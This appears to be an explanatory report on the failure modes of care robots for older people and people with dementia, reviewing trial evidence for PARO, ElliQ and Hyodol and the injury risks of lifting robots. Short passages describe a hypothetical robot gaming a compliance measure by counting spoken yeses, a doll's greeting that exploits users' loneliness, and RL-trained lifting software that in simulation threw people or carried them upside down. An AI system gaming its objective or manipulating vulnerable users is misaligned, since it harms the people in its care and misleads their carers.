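# Failure Modes of Robots in the Care of Older and Cognitively Impaired People

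## Care robots, their users and what counts as a failure

A care robot is a physical machine that senses and acts to help, monitor or keep company with a person who needs care. A few care robots lift people out of bed or steady them as they walk. Many more sit on a table or in a lap and purr, chat or remind someone to take a pill. Most users are old. Many have dementia, a lasting decline in memory, reasoning and communication that is caused by brain disease and interferes with daily life. Others have mild cognitive impairment, a measurable decline in memory or thinking that leaves a person largely independent.

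Families and governments turn to care robots because human help is scarce and expensive. Home care for a relative with dementia costs American families nearly $6,000 a month on average, according to a University of New Hampshire researcher cited in *UNH's Dementia Care Robot Project Enters Home Testing* (Sanborn, 2025). In South Korea, the worry is isolation. The country recorded more than 3,920 "lonely deaths" in 2024, in which people died alone and lay undiscovered for some time, according to *In ageing South Korea, AI dolls care for the elderly* (AFP, published in The Star). The people who receive the robots tend to be frail. The average client of New York State's Office for the Aging, which gives robots away, is an 83-year-old woman with a low income and four to ten chronic conditions (Fortune, 2023). How much the robots help such people is still disputed.

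### The machines

Robotic pets are the simplest kind. The most studied is PARO, a furry robotic harp seal. *Social robot design preferences as reported by stakeholders* (Green, Dao and colleagues, 2026) describes animal-like robots as soft machines that register touch, sound and infrared signals and respond with movements and noises. PARO cries like a seal but does not speak, and its effect on people seems to come mostly from movement, touch and eye contact. The Joy for All cat is much simpler. Its American maker, Ageless Innovation, lists motion and touch sensors, a purr that the user can feel, and four C batteries. AARP, the American association for older people, gives a price of $125 to $140. Pets like these select from a small set of responses, and nobody controls them remotely.

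Hyodol is a South Korean talking companion, a cloth doll in the shape of a seven-year-old child. Park's *Gwangju Dong-gu Distributes Care Robot 'Hyodori' to Seniors with Mild Cognitive Impairment* reports that the doll a Gwangju district handed out in 2020 responded to voice and touch and detected its owner's movements. The current doll converses through ChatGPT, which runs on a language model (an AI system that is trained on text and generates replies). It also plays scripts that Kim Ji-hee, the head of the company, based on interviews with older people. It reminds its owner about meals and medicine, and sometimes asks them to pat its head or hold its hand. Users agree in advance that the doll will send certain recordings about their sleep, mood, meals and pain to their welfare workers.

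ElliQ, made by the Israeli company Intuition Robotics, looks like a small lamp with a swivelling head, beside a touch screen. Unlike a smart speaker, which waits for a command, ElliQ can light up and start talking when someone walks into the room. *Forget Gen Z* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes Anthony Niemiec, an 88-year-old widower in Beacon, New York, whose ElliQ asks him each morning how he slept. ElliQ uses several language models and stored details about the user to hold conversations, according to *Negotiating independence* (Oitzman and Demaitre, 2026). A final layer of hard-coded rules limits what it can say. The device also has a camera, which it uses for balance and fall-risk tests. Relatives can use an app to set goals and see how much the person uses the device (Intuition Robotics, *ElliQ, the AI Smart Care Device, to Help Washington Medicaid Recipients*, 2026), but the company's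 chief executive, Dor Skuler, told Oitzman and Demaitre that no goal takes effect until the user agrees to it.

Humanoids have heads, arms and usually a voice. The two most common in care research are Pepper, which rolls on wheels and has a tablet on its chest, and NAO, which is about knee-high and walks. Humanoids interact mainly through speech recognition, and some can also detect objects. In many experiments a hidden operator chooses what the robot says, a set-up that roboticists call "Wizard of Oz", so a fluent conversation in a study may depend a good deal on the operator. Avatar robots are designed to let a person elsewhere speak and gesture through them. Under the Tokyo Metropolitan Government's *令和８年度 介護現場におけるDX・タスクシェア促進事業*, a subsidy for the 2026 fiscal year, 50 care facilities can each recover three quarters of up to 2.4 million yen spent on avatar and similar robots that take over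 part of the staff's conversation with residents.

Stretch, made by the Californian company Hello Robot, is a wheeled pole with a telescoping gripper. It can fetch a bottle of water and hold it while someone drinks through a straw. O'Brien (2026), in *The elderly and injured are using robots as home care support*, describes one in the New Hampshire flat of Brian Marquis, 59, who has a traumatic brain injury and dementia. Several times a day it rolls into the living room and asks him a yes-or-no question, such as whether he wants to exercise. If he says yes, its screen plays a workout video. Cameras and sensors on the robot and around the home track where it and the people nearby are. The robot prompts him to wash only after he has gone into the bathroom.

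The UNH researchers write a separate set of such rules for each household. Some depend on the time of day and others on where the person is or what they are doing. Sanborn mentions one that suggested that the man take a walk with his wife whenever the temperature rose above 65 degrees Fahrenheit. The robot runs without an operator in the homes, and the team calls it fully autonomous. But an engineer operated one at a university demonstration in April 2026, so a photograph or video of Stretch at work is poor evidence of what it does by itself.

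Lifting and walking robots carry or steady the body. With Hug, sold by the Japanese company Fuji, the person leans forward onto a padded support, the machine raises them, and a carer at the controls turns them towards a wheelchair. Care workers want more of these robots. In a 2026 survey of 115 South Korean nursing home workers, moving people between beds and chairs scored 72.3 out of 100 for burden, the highest of any task, as The Korea Daily's *Care Robots* (2026) reports. Waseda University in Tokyo and others are still researching humanoids that can turn or dress a person without a carer's physical help.

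### How many are in use

The cheapest machines are by far the most common. Ageless Innovation had counted 750,000 "adoptions" of its Joy for All pets by May 2026, according to a company release, Santélog's *Robotic Companion Pets from Ageless Innovation Reach 750,000 Adoptions*. That total is cumulative, so it includes pets that are no longer used. McKnight's Senior Living reported that New York State alone had given out 31,500 robotic pets by 2024.

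The company behind Hyodol said in June 2026 that about 14,500 of the dolls were in use in South Korea, across private homes, local government schemes and nursing homes. The same month, *7살 손주 ‘효돌이’로 돌봄 주고받는 쌍방향 소통* (구, 2026), an article in the newspaper Segye Ilbo, gave a much lower figure of about 500 dolls across 185 local governments. That would be fewer than three per government, which seems low for public schemes that have run since 2019, but neither figure comes with an explanation of how the dolls were counted. A second cloth doll, Chorong-i, is in use in 124 local governments, according to *‘말벗 AI’에 의존하는 노인들* (구, 2026), by the same reporter.

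ElliQ's maker says the robot was in "thousands of homes" in March 2026. The number may grow quickly, because Washington State's Medicaid programme now pays for the device and has not capped how many eligible people can have one, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Intuition Robotics secures Medicaid coverage for social AI robot ElliQ*.

Hello Robot sells Stretch for nearly $30,000, but the dementia care system that UNH built on it went to five families for about six months each. Momotaz Begum, who leads the technical work, described the system in late 2025 as "a research prototype maintained by graduate students". Advance orders can also make a device look more established than it is. The robotic dog Jennie had more than 23,000 pre-orders and waitlist sign-ups in June 2026 but had not yet reached its first customers, according to Pet Age's *Tombot Closes Series A3 Growth Financing to Expand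 Companion Robotics Product Line* (2026).

Research has concentrated on robots other than the ones people most often own. Bhowmick, Warren and colleagues (2026), in *Robots for Older Adults with Cognitive Impairment*, reviewed 112 studies and found that PARO accounted for about half of the social robots in them. Most of the studies took place in laboratories or long-term care facilities. A 78-year-old living alone with a talking doll is in a rather different situation, which has been studied much less.

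### What dementia takes away

About 52 million people had dementia in 2019, and Green and colleagues cite a projection of roughly 140 million by 2050. Mild cognitive impairment is less serious, and a person with it may miss an appointment or lose track of a long instruction but still run a household. Some people with it later develop dementia, while others remain stable or improve.

Clinicians usually divide dementia into mild, moderate and severe stages. In the mild stage, people forget recent conversations and struggle with bills or a new appliance, but they can generally say what they like and what annoys them. By the moderate stage, they need help with dressing and meals, lose track of the date or where they are, and may not follow an explanation longer than a sentence or two. In the severe stage, they speak only a few words or none and depend on others for nearly everything. Symptoms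 don't always follow this order. Frontotemporal dementia can damage judgement or language while memory remains relatively intact. People with Lewy body dementia have good and bad hours, so the same person might notice a robot's mistake in the morning and miss it after lunch.

When a robot makes an error, the user has to notice it, remember it until they can tell someone, and describe it. They may also need to switch the robot off in the meantime. Of these abilities, mild cognitive impairment mostly affects memory. A woman whose robot announces the same tablet twice may find that strange at the time but have forgotten it by the evening, when her daughter phones.

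People with mild dementia also start to lose the ability to notice the robot's mistakes. To recognize a wrong reminder, they have to know what day it is or whether they have already taken the pill, which is what the family got the robot to tell them. A person with moderate dementia may not realize that the voice in the room comes from the robot on the table, let alone find its switch or plug. Someone with severe dementia can still pull away or cry out, but another person has to work out why.

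Makers set some limits on who should use their robots. ElliQ's product page, for example, describes it as unsuitable for people with severe cognitive impairment. But a robot can stay in the home as its owner's dementia gets worse. Niemiec has had his ElliQ for about four years, and some people go from mild dementia to moderate or beyond in that time. Nothing in the purchase prompts a later check of whether the device still suits its owner.

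### Why complaints don't find the faults

Most companies learn about faults in a consumer product because customers complain or send it back. This works for care robots too when the user is capable. Niemiec sometimes tells ElliQ to leave him alone for a while. One man in the UNH trial wanted a daily reminder to put on the right shoes for his walk, then decided it was intrusive and made him feel less independent. He could explain this to a research team whose job was to listen.

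People with dementia who can't put a complaint into words express it through behaviour, such as shouting or pushing the robot off the table. Agitation and anxiety are also common symptoms of dementia, so a tired care worker can easily mistake a protest against the robot for a symptom.

That leaves carers to report problems, but a large part of a robot's appeal is that the carer can be somewhere else. Research is also liable to miss problems. Of the 116 people who completed the survey by Green and colleagues, 90 were relatives or friends of someone with dementia and 11 had dementia themselves, and the researchers left those 11 out of part of the statistical analysis. In the review by Bhowmick and colleagues, around 19% of studies did not specify how they had assessed cognitive impairment, and many of these relied on caregivers' reports. Most did not separate their results by type or severity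 of impairment. A robot that suited people with mild impairment but distressed people with severe dementia could appear moderately successful in such a study.

Usage records don't fill the gap either. Participants in ElliQ's Washington pilot engaged with it 60 times a day on average, which the company presents as a sign of success. It may well be, but the figure doesn't distinguish a joke from a widow's fifth anxious question about where her dead husband has gone.

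### What counts as a failure

A care robot fails when its use harms the person, or when it doesn't do something that the person or their carers have reasonably come to count on, whether or not any part of it malfunctioned. This definition is more useful for care than the usual engineering one, in which a machine fails when it stops meeting its specification. If a woman's son stopped visiting on Sundays because he felt her robot doll kept her company, that would count as a failure even if the doll had run perfectly for two years. Oh Sun-hwa, a nurse who had seen the Hyodol doll ease depression in people living alone, told AFP that she worried about families visiting less for this reason.

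Under this definition, a fall alarm that has silently lost its connection has failed even if nobody has fallen yet, while a frozen screen that nobody was relying on hardly matters. A failure also differs from an "adverse event", which in a trial means any harm that occurs while a device is in use, whatever the cause. If a resident catches pneumonia during a PARO study, for example, that is an adverse event but not a failure of the robotic seal.

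Whether a companion robot harms someone depends on what it is compared with, and people will disagree about the right comparison. Defenders can fairly say that the alternative to a talking doll is often no company at all, and that comparing the doll with a devoted daughter is unfair. That seems right for someone who already had no visitors, but it is less convincing if the doll is part of the reason the visits stopped.

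Some failures in which nothing breaks already have names in AI alignment research, the effort to make AI systems do what people actually intend.

Overreliance means following or depending on a system when it is wrong or unable to do what is expected of it. Brian Marquis's wife, Brenda, used to be afraid to leave him at home for long. Now she goes out for groceries or a game of mahjong because, she told O'Brien, "Robbie's gonna take care of him". Robbie is the couple's name for their Stretch robot. Her trust may be well placed for meals, drinks and exercise prompts, and O'Brien's story mentions no accident. It would become overreliance if Brian fell and needed lifting, because the robot's gripper can carry a water bottle but can't lift a man off the floor.

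Manipulation is influencing someone by exploiting a weakness or bypassing their judgement instead of giving them reasons. When its owner comes home, Hyodol plays a greeting that includes the words "I waited for you all day" and a request to come along next time. Kim wrote it as the warmest welcome she could imagine, and she made the doll seem dependent so that its owners would feel needed. A user who knows that nobody was waiting can enjoy the greeting as make-believe. If a lonely woman with dementia believes it and starts staying in to avoid upsetting the doll, the greeting has changed her behaviour by exploiting her loneliness and impaired judgement, and Kim's good intentions don't alter that effect.

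In specification gaming, a system scores well on its stated objective while failing its purpose. This usually happens because the objective is a proxy, something easy to count that stands in for the outcome that matters. UNH (2026) says its robot gives health prompts and "ensures" that people comply with them, so the system needs some test of compliance. If the test were a spoken yes, a man tired of the prompts could say yes to stop them and leave his tablets in the box, and the robot would record a dose taken. A robot built to collect as many yeses as possible would then score better by nagging more. UNH reports no such case from its home tests.

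## Weak evidence of benefit and extra work for staff

The measured benefits of care robots are small so far, and much of the best evidence concerns just one, the robotic seal PARO. A care home might reasonably tolerate some failures in a robot if it helped residents a lot.

### The seal and the switched-off seal

Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017) ran probably the most informative test of PARO, reported in *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia Symptoms*. They recruited 415 residents with dementia in 28 long-term care facilities in South-East Queensland, Australia, and randomly assigned whole facilities so that residents in one group wouldn't stroke another group's robot in a shared lounge. Nine facilities received PARO, ten received the same seal as a plush toy with its robotic features disabled, and nine continued usual care. Residents in both seal groups spent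 15 minutes with the seal three times a week for ten weeks, without a facilitator.

The trial is useful because it included a seal with its robotic features disabled. Almost anything new and soft might cheer up a resident, so comparing the robot only with usual care can't show whether the robotics matter.

On video, residents with the working PARO robot seal talked more and looked at it more than residents with the toy seal did, but PARO had no other advantage over the toy. Compared with usual care, PARO increased pleasure and reduced agitation on the videos, and residents with either seal spent less time in a neutral mood.

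The team also measured agitation with the short form of the Cohen-Mansfield Agitation Inventory, a standard questionnaire about how often a resident does things like pace or shout, and found no difference between the three groups. This may be because PARO calms people while it is in their lap but the effect fades soon afterwards. That could still help someone who gets distressed every afternoon, but it isn't a lasting treatment. Engagement, the only clear improvement, is easy to film and count, but residents who are more engaged don't necessarily feel better.

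PARO also showed no advantage in a cost analysis of the same trial. It cost $50.47 more per resident than usual care, and the toy cost $37.26 more. Each point of improvement on the agitation questionnaire cost $13.01 with PARO and $12.85 with the toy. These costs per point are uncertain because neither implied improvement, roughly 3.9 points for PARO and 2.9 for the toy, differed reliably from zero. Both options were much cheaper than published estimates for group activities or sensory therapies. A home that wants to try one could reasonably start with the toy.

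Another team plans a similar comparison with LOVOT, a companion robot that moves around by itself. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Robotic Support for Enhanced Later Life (RoSELL)* (2025) describes a trial that will compare the active robot with the same robot sitting still and responding only to touch, and with no robot.

### What 34 trials add up to

*Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies* (Kim and Jeon, 2026) reviewed 34 randomised trials with 2,476 participants and pooled the results of 20. Fourteen trials studied older people with dementia or mild cognitive impairment, but 13 studied children, most of them autistic. Only two trials took place in homes or the community.

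Trials use different questionnaires, so Kim and Jeon converted the results to a common effect size, Hedges' *g*. This is the difference in average score between the robot group and the comparison group, divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores between people), with a correction for small samples. If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.44 means that the average person in the robot group did better than about 67% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Positive numbers in the table mean that the robot group did better.

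| Outcome | Trials | Effect size (*g*) | 95% confidence interval | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuropsychiatric symptoms | 6 | 0.44 | 0.03 to 0.84 | −0.42 to 1.30 |
| Quality of life | 5 | 0.15 | −0.41 to 0.71 | −0.86 to 1.16 |
| Depression | 7 | 0.20 | −0.08 to 0.49 | −0.36 to 0.76 |
| Agitation | 4 | 0.32 | −0.07 to 0.71 | −0.26 to 0.89 |
| Stress and pain | 6 | 0.53 | −0.48 to 1.53 | −1.57 to 2.62 |
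| Social and communication skills | 5 | 0.45 | −0.52 to 1.42 | −1.66 to 2.56 |
| Cognitive function | 4 | 0.18 | −0.62 to 0.98 | −1.11 to 1.47 |

The confidence interval is the range of average effects that fit the data reasonably well. If it includes zero, the trials can't rule out that robots make no difference on average. Only the interval for neuropsychiatric symptoms, such as delusions, anxiety and apathy, excluded zero. The figure for social skills isn't evidence about dementia, because all five trials behind it enrolled autistic children.

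The prediction interval matters more to a manager considering a robot. It gives the range of true effects a new setting might see, and it is wider because effects vary from place to place. For neuropsychiatric symptoms, the variance between trials was 0.088, and uncertainty about the average adds roughly 0.025. The square root of the total is about 0.34, and multiplying that by 2.57, the factor for six trials, gives 0.86 on either side of the average of 0.44. All seven prediction intervals include zero, so even where the average looks good, a particular home might see no benefit or a slight worsening.

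The one significant result is also fragile. When Kim and Jeon left out each of the six trials in turn, the result stayed significant only once. A 2017 trial of PARO by Petersen and colleagues is hard to interpret because its abstract reports that anxiety and depression scores rose in the robot group, while its conclusion describes a fall in anxiety. Kim and Jeon treated the numbers as improvements. Without that trial, the average drops only to 0.40, but the confidence interval then includes zero. The review also mistakenly credits one agitation result to two trials, so small differences between its figures don't deserve much weight.

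The largest effect on neuropsychiatric symptoms, 1.05, came from a four-month trial of the cheap Joy for All pets in British care homes. A smaller study of robotic pets enrolled 50 older people living in the community, 24 of whom had dementia. According to Psychiatric News, positive emotion scores rose from 40.7 to 45.9 over four weeks in the group with pets and fell slightly in the control group, but negative emotions declined equally in both. The ratings came from caregivers, who presumably knew who had a pet.

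This problem affects the whole field, because researchers cannot hide a robot from the people using it. Kim and Jeon rated none of the 34 trials as having a low risk of bias. They had low certainty in the result for neuropsychiatric symptoms and very low certainty in the other six results. Many trials are also small. Cui, Li and colleagues found in *Humanoid Robot–Assisted Support for Health Care in Older Adults* that 34 of 59 studies of humanoids for older people had no more than 25 participants.

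Harms are even harder to assess. Kim and Jeon planned to extract adverse events and dropouts from every trial, but they don't report how many trials recorded adverse events, and none of their seven pooled outcomes measures safety. Some results suggest that effects vary between people. In a Spanish trial, people at a day centre who used PARO ended up with a slightly worse quality of life than those who didn't, while a Norwegian trial found a quality-of-life benefit only among residents with severe dementia. Either result could be due to chance, but an average across participants would hide such differences.

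### Why other reviews are more favourable

*Intelligent Robot Interventions for People With Dementia*, a 2025 review by Fan, Zhao and colleagues, is more encouraging. It included only people with dementia, so it is more relevant to care homes than a review that includes children. Robots reduced agitation by 0.36 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.17 to 0.56) and also reduced anxiety. They had no significant effect on neuropsychiatric symptoms, depression, cognition or quality of life.

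The two reviews estimate similar effects on agitation, 0.36 and 0.32, but differ in how much uncertainty they report. Fan and colleagues used a fixed-effect model, which assumes that every trial estimates the same underlying effect. Kim and Jeon let the effect vary between trials and corrected for the small number of trials. With four trials, this correction multiplies the standard error by about 3.2 instead of the usual 2, which makes the confidence interval much wider. The reviews also pooled different trials, with only the Australian and Norwegian studies in common. Four trials are too few to test whether the effect is constant, so the wider interval seems safer.

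The anxiety result is weaker because it comes from only two trials with 102 people in total, and one of them is the Petersen trial with the contradictory report.

A second favourable review, *Effectiveness of Robot Care Intervention and Maintenance for People with Dementia* (2025), combined 20 randomised trials and found an overall effect of 0.286 and a similar effect, 0.279, for whether the benefit lasted. If the benefit does last, this suggests that robots can help even when no one is holding them. But the overall effect is an average across many outcomes, so it doesn't show which symptoms improved.

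For agitation, Kim and Jeon compared the robot group in the Australian trial with the usual-care group and left out the toy group. Fan and colleagues did the same. Some of the benefit in their averages may therefore come from having something soft to hold.

Fan and colleagues point out that drugs for the behavioural symptoms of dementia typically do little and can have serious side effects. Even a robot with a small, uncertain benefit could therefore still be worth trying before a sedative, as long as somebody watches how the person reacts.

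### The claim that ElliQ cut loneliness by 95%

ElliQ's makers often quote a far more impressive result than any in these reviews. In August 2023, Intuition Robotics and the New York State Office for the Aging announced that a pilot had reduced loneliness by 95%, according to Robotics 24/7. *'She Makes Me Laugh'* (Small, 2026) was still repeating the figure in February 2026.

The 95% figure is almost certainly the percentage of people who felt less lonely, not the amount by which loneliness fell. *The Results Are In* (Andruszkiewicz, 2023), a company blog post from the same month, reported that ElliQ had reduced loneliness for 95.9% of respondents to a user survey. Cutting loneliness by 95% would nearly eliminate it, whereas 95% of people could truthfully report feeling a little less lonely and still be lonely most evenings.

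The New York sample in *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* (Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues, 2024) consisted of 107 people who had kept the robot for at least 30 days, so it would exclude anyone who gave up in the first month. The announcement referred to more than 800 New Yorkers, but Fortune reported the following month that just over 300 had received a robot so far.

Broadbent and colleagues describe a wider survey in which ElliQ itself questioned users, and 173 of the 278 people approached replied. The paper reports that 80% agreed or strongly agreed that they felt less lonely when the robot was with them. Andruszkiewicz's 95.9% appears to come from the same survey, since she gives the same two totals. The company may have reached the higher figure by also counting milder agreement. The paper's figure for improved quality of life rises from 74% to 90% when it includes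 people who answered "somewhat better".

The people who replied had used the robot on more days than those who didn't. Some may also have been too polite to say that a companion robot was no help. More seriously, the survey asked people to judge the robot's effect for themselves, and the paper describes no comparison group. Fortune interviewed a widow whose husband of 65 years had died the previous November. She wondered whether she could have got through the months of grief without ElliQ. Her account deserves to be taken seriously, but grief often eases over a year anyway, and only a comparison with similar people who had no robot could separate the robot's effect from the effect of time.

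*CoBot-I-7 scale study finds that Intuition Robotics' ElliQ provides companionship* (Demaitre, 2024) refers to "randomized controls", which don't appear in the paper it covers. Elizabeth Broadbent, the paper's lead author, explains in the article that Intuition Robotics mainly ran the study and that a randomised trial should come next. Dor Skuler, the company's chief executive, is a co-author of the paper.

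Baycrest's *Effects of a Proactive Social Robot for Older Adults in Reducing Loneliness*, a randomised trial of ElliQ, enrolled 54 people aged 70 or over who lived alone, about half the number planned. One group had the robot for eight weeks while the other waited to receive it. The registry lists the trial as completed but shows no results, so the public evidence for ElliQ still comes from surveys.

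### Hyodol and other talking robots

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Socially Assistive Robot Hyodol for Depressive Symptoms of Community-Dwelling Older Adults*, followed 278 users of the Hyodol doll in areas with few medical services. Nearly all of them lived alone. After about six months, the number at high risk of depression had fallen from 92 to 51. Average loneliness had fallen from 44.0 to 41.3 on a scale from 20 to 80, and users took their medicines more reliably.

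This study had no control group either. The participants were also receiving home care, and the researchers gave them video sessions for depression assessment and counseling. The first survey took place in winter and the second between July and November, so the change of season might have improved their mood. Users who started more free conversations with the doll improved more, but feeling better may have led them to talk more. Among the 14 participants clinicians had diagnosed with significant depressive symptoms, neither depression nor loneliness changed significantly. Jung and colleagues call their findings preliminary and recommend standalone use of the doll mainly for people with mild symptoms.

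*A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes another set of Hyodol data in which reductions in loneliness and depression were not statistically significant. It also covers a separate two-month study in which isolation, loneliness and depression all improved more in 30 older people given an AI care robot than in 30 controls.

The clearest randomised evidence for a talking robot at home comes from *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness* (Murayama and Takase, 2025), which reports a Japanese trial. It assigned 73 lonely older people to four weeks with a small robot called BOCCO emo or to no intervention. Loneliness fell by 3.1 points more on a 20-to-80 scale in the robot group. The researchers had planned the trial around a 7-point difference, which they considered meaningful.

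However, trained human operators working in shifts around the clock wrote BOCCO emo's replies. The trial tested human attention delivered through a robot, so it can't show that software would do as well. It also excluded people with cognitive impairment.

In *The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial*, Papadopoulos, Castro and colleagues (2022) gave care home residents up to 18 hours with the humanoid robot Pepper over two weeks. Emotional wellbeing improved compared with usual care among the 33 residents who finished, but loneliness did not improve significantly.

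### The work that robots make

Kim and Jeon found that benefits for people with dementia were most consistent when trained staff led PARO sessions of 20 to 30 minutes, two or three times a week, for at least ten weeks. Three 30-minute sessions a week for ten weeks would take 15 hours of staff time for one resident. Group sessions would spread that time across several residents, but a home that buys PARO to free up staff may be giving up the staff-led sessions, which have the best evidence.

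*Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), based on fieldwork by the anthropologist James Wright, describes how robots took up staff time in a Japanese care home that was trying out PARO, Pepper and the lifting robot Hug. Staff stopped using Hug after a few days because wheeling it from room to room took too long. Pepper was supposed to lead exercise sessions, but a care worker had to stand beside it and copy its movements to get residents to join in. PARO was more popular, but staff had to watch it closely, and one resident kept trying to remove its fur. Staff also had to charge, clean and store the machines, and explain them again to residents who had forgotten what they were.

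Dutch care workers gave a more positive account of SARA, a robot that plays music, videos and quizzes. Zuurbier and Smaling (2025) interviewed seven staff, four of them in dementia care, for *Healthcare professionals’ experiences with the SARA robot in long-term care*. One woman usually complained through her morning wash, so staff programmed SARA with her favourite songs, and she sang along while they finished the whole routine. Videos of horses and cows calmed a restless former farmer.

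Some of the seven interviewees said that SARA already saved them time, and all thought it eventually could. But programming personal content took too long, and staff had to move the robot by hand. In dementia care, the extra noise and images sometimes made distress worse, so someone had to stay close enough to notice. Because there were so few interviewees, and some were recruited through the robot's supplier, the study is better evidence of what the work involves than of how much there is.

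When robots are used in people's homes, some of the extra work falls to technicians and doctors. Broadbent and colleagues report that ElliQ users needed telephone support and technicians who could visit. Doctors didn't have time to read detailed daily reports from dozens of robots, so the company drew up a weekly summary. Broadbent and colleagues argue that doctors should be paid to read it.

Economists who studied far more homes than Wright's one reached more favourable conclusions. In *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (2021), Karen Eggleston, Yong Suk Lee and Toshiaki Iizuka analysed a survey of Japanese nursing homes. Some prefectures subsidised robots more generously than others, which helped them separate the effect of robots from other differences between homes that buy them and homes that don't. Homes with robots employed more care workers and nurses on flexible contracts and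 had less difficulty keeping staff. When the three economists later followed homes over time, they found that those adopting robots also used fewer restraints and had fewer pressure sores.

These findings can be reconciled with Wright's. Employing more people alongside robots may benefit residents, but it doesn't save labour. The economists also counted monitoring equipment as robots, and their later study found that the link with staffing was strongest for those devices. A sensor that alerts night staff when someone is getting out of bed can spare them a round of the corridor, and it doesn't need a staff member beside it while it operates. The staffing results therefore support buying bed sensors more than buying Pepper.

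## Falls and injuries from lifting, walking aids and moving robots

Lifting robots could spare care workers a lot of back pain. Carers in Japan lift people from a bed into a wheelchair about 40 times a day on average, and this work is a major cause of lower back pain, according to *The strong robot with the gentle touch* (2015), a press release from the Japanese research institute RIKEN. But a robot strong enough to lift an adult can also break a bone. Few public records describe injuries from care robots, and most of the evidence comes from laboratory demonstrations and from devices that do similar jobs, such as hoists, walkers and rehabilitation machines.

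### A transfer from bed to wheelchair

*Into My Arms* (Miller, Almheiri and colleagues, 2026) reports that AIREC, a humanoid on a wheeled base, moved a medical dummy from a hospital bed to a wheelchair with no human help during the transfer. The team believes this is a first for a humanoid. Earlier Japanese robots had lifted real people, but a carer had to do part of the work, such as lifting the legs. The dummy was 155 cm tall but weighed only 15 kg, about as much as a four-year-old. The team loosely wrapped the dummy's wrists and knees together to simplify the task.

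The team trained AIREC's software entirely in simulation by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. The physical robot couldn't adjust if the dummy slipped, because it only replayed movements recorded from the simulation, at a third of the original rate. The transfer involves sensing the body, placing the arms, lifting, turning and lowering, and each step could be harder with a living person.

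The robot first has to locate the person's body. In the simulation, the software received the exact positions of the shoulders, thighs and waist. For the real transfer, the team measured the dummy part by part and arranged the room to match the simulated one. A person in bed may be curled up under a blanket and may move while the robot is reaching for them. Miller and colleagues consider touch sensors across the robot's whole body essential for future versions, partly because something can block its view of the person.

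To lift someone from a bed, a robot has to get its arms between the person and the mattress. Older people's skin tears easily, and an arm sliding under someone's back can drag on it. A person with dementia may not understand why a machine is reaching underneath them, and may push it away or grab it. A human carer would normally notice, stop and explain, but a robot replaying a recorded movement continues until the movement ends or it reaches one of its own limits.

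To lift a person, AIREC needs enough torque, or turning force, at its joints. The torque required is the weight multiplied by its horizontal distance from the joint. Miller and colleagues estimate that holding a 50 kg person, plus the robot's own 25 kg arm, half a metre from the shoulder takes about 375 newton-metres at each shoulder. AIREC's shoulder motors are rated for 220. The estimate seems to put the person's whole weight on each shoulder (75 kg × 10 m/s² × 0.5 m), but even if the two arms shared that weight equally, each shoulder would need about 250 newton-metres. The same calculation for the dummy gives about 160. Since 50 kg is light for an adult, AIREC can't yet lift most of the people it is meant for.

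Stronger motors exist, so that problem looks solvable, but keeping hold of the person may be harder. When an expert tried to lift the dummy by controlling AIREC remotely, it kept slipping faster than the operator could react. The team also trained the software in simulation, applying random forces of 300 to 500 newtons to the simulated person's chest to imitate spasms and tremors. The software learned a tighter hold, with one hand over the person's shoulder. This could prevent a fall during a spasm, but if a frightened person is trying to get free, it could bruise or more seriously injure them, and it would restrain them against their will.

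AIREC also had to turn 90 degrees with the dummy in its arms. To avoid toppling, it makes an emergency stop if its balance point leaves a 12-centimetre square. A real person might grab the bed rail during the turn, and the pull could unbalance the robot or wrench the person's shoulder.

Lowering the person into the wheelchair caused the most trouble. The seat was only 45 cm high, so the robot had to compromise between a secure grip and its own balance. In the simulation the wheelchair was fixed in place, and the software learned to push against it, which would tip a real one over. The team solved this by making the simulated chair bulkier so that the robot would keep away from it. The real robot also often stopped during lowering because its joints had come close to their limits, and the team couldn't fix this. Such a stop leaves the person held in the air above the wheelchair until someone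 arrives who knows how to get them down, so stopping is not the safe response it is for most machines.

Some runs failed even though the robot replayed the same movements, and the failures in simulation were far worse. Before the team added its own guidance, the software earned reward mainly for getting the person closer to the chair. In the harder of two simulated transfers, one of five training runs ended with the robot carrying the person upside down by the ankles. In two others it threw the person overhead, and in a fourth it flipped them over. The team fixed this by rewarding the robot for keeping its arms close to the body and by suggesting a rough path for the person to travel along. However, the simulated people weighed 33 kg at most, and Miller and colleagues say the demonstration doesn't show that AIREC is ready for humans. They see safety as a more basic obstacle than strength,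 because a typical neural network offers no guarantee against dangerous movements when the situation changes slightly.

The case for continuing is that people who can't move by themselves have to wait for someone else whenever they want to get up. Miller and colleagues quote Henry Evans, who became mute and quadriplegic after a stroke in 2002 and sees robots as "the best hope for significant independence" for severely disabled people. Evans understands what a robot is doing and can judge whether the risk is worth it, but someone with moderate dementia often can't, so a robot that suited Evans might be wrong for them.

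### Why Robear stopped and Hug spread slowly

Robear, a lifting robot that RIKEN announced in 2015, already had some of what AIREC lacks. Its rubber touch sensors and torque sensors helped it move gently, and its joints gave way a little when they met resistance. It could lift 80 kg, according to TechCentral.ie, but a person had to control it by guiding its arm or using a tablet. It weighed 140 kg, and RIKEN had no plans to sell it. Toshiharu Mukai, who led the project, told TechCentral.ie that a commercial version would have to be much simpler and cheaper, with only two or three motors. RIKEN closed the research centre that built Robear about five weeks after announcing the robot.

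Hug is much closer to what Mukai had in mind, and it did reach the market. FUJI's *移乗サポートロボットHug L1*, a product sheet for the model that went on sale in March 2026, reports about 6,000 sales across the series and a price of 1.03 million yen. The machine weighs 30 kg and has a two-button remote control. A carer positions the person and presses the buttons, so Hug avoids the hardest parts of AIREC's task.

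FUJI recommends Hug for people who can sit on the edge of a bed, grip with their armpits and understand the carer's instructions, which rules out many people with advanced dementia. But *Investigating proficiency using a lift-type transfer support device for effective care* (2022), a study in Japanese care homes, included users with a fair degree of cognitive impairment and suggests that Hug could even suit some people with more severe impairment if they can hold the handles when a carer guides them.

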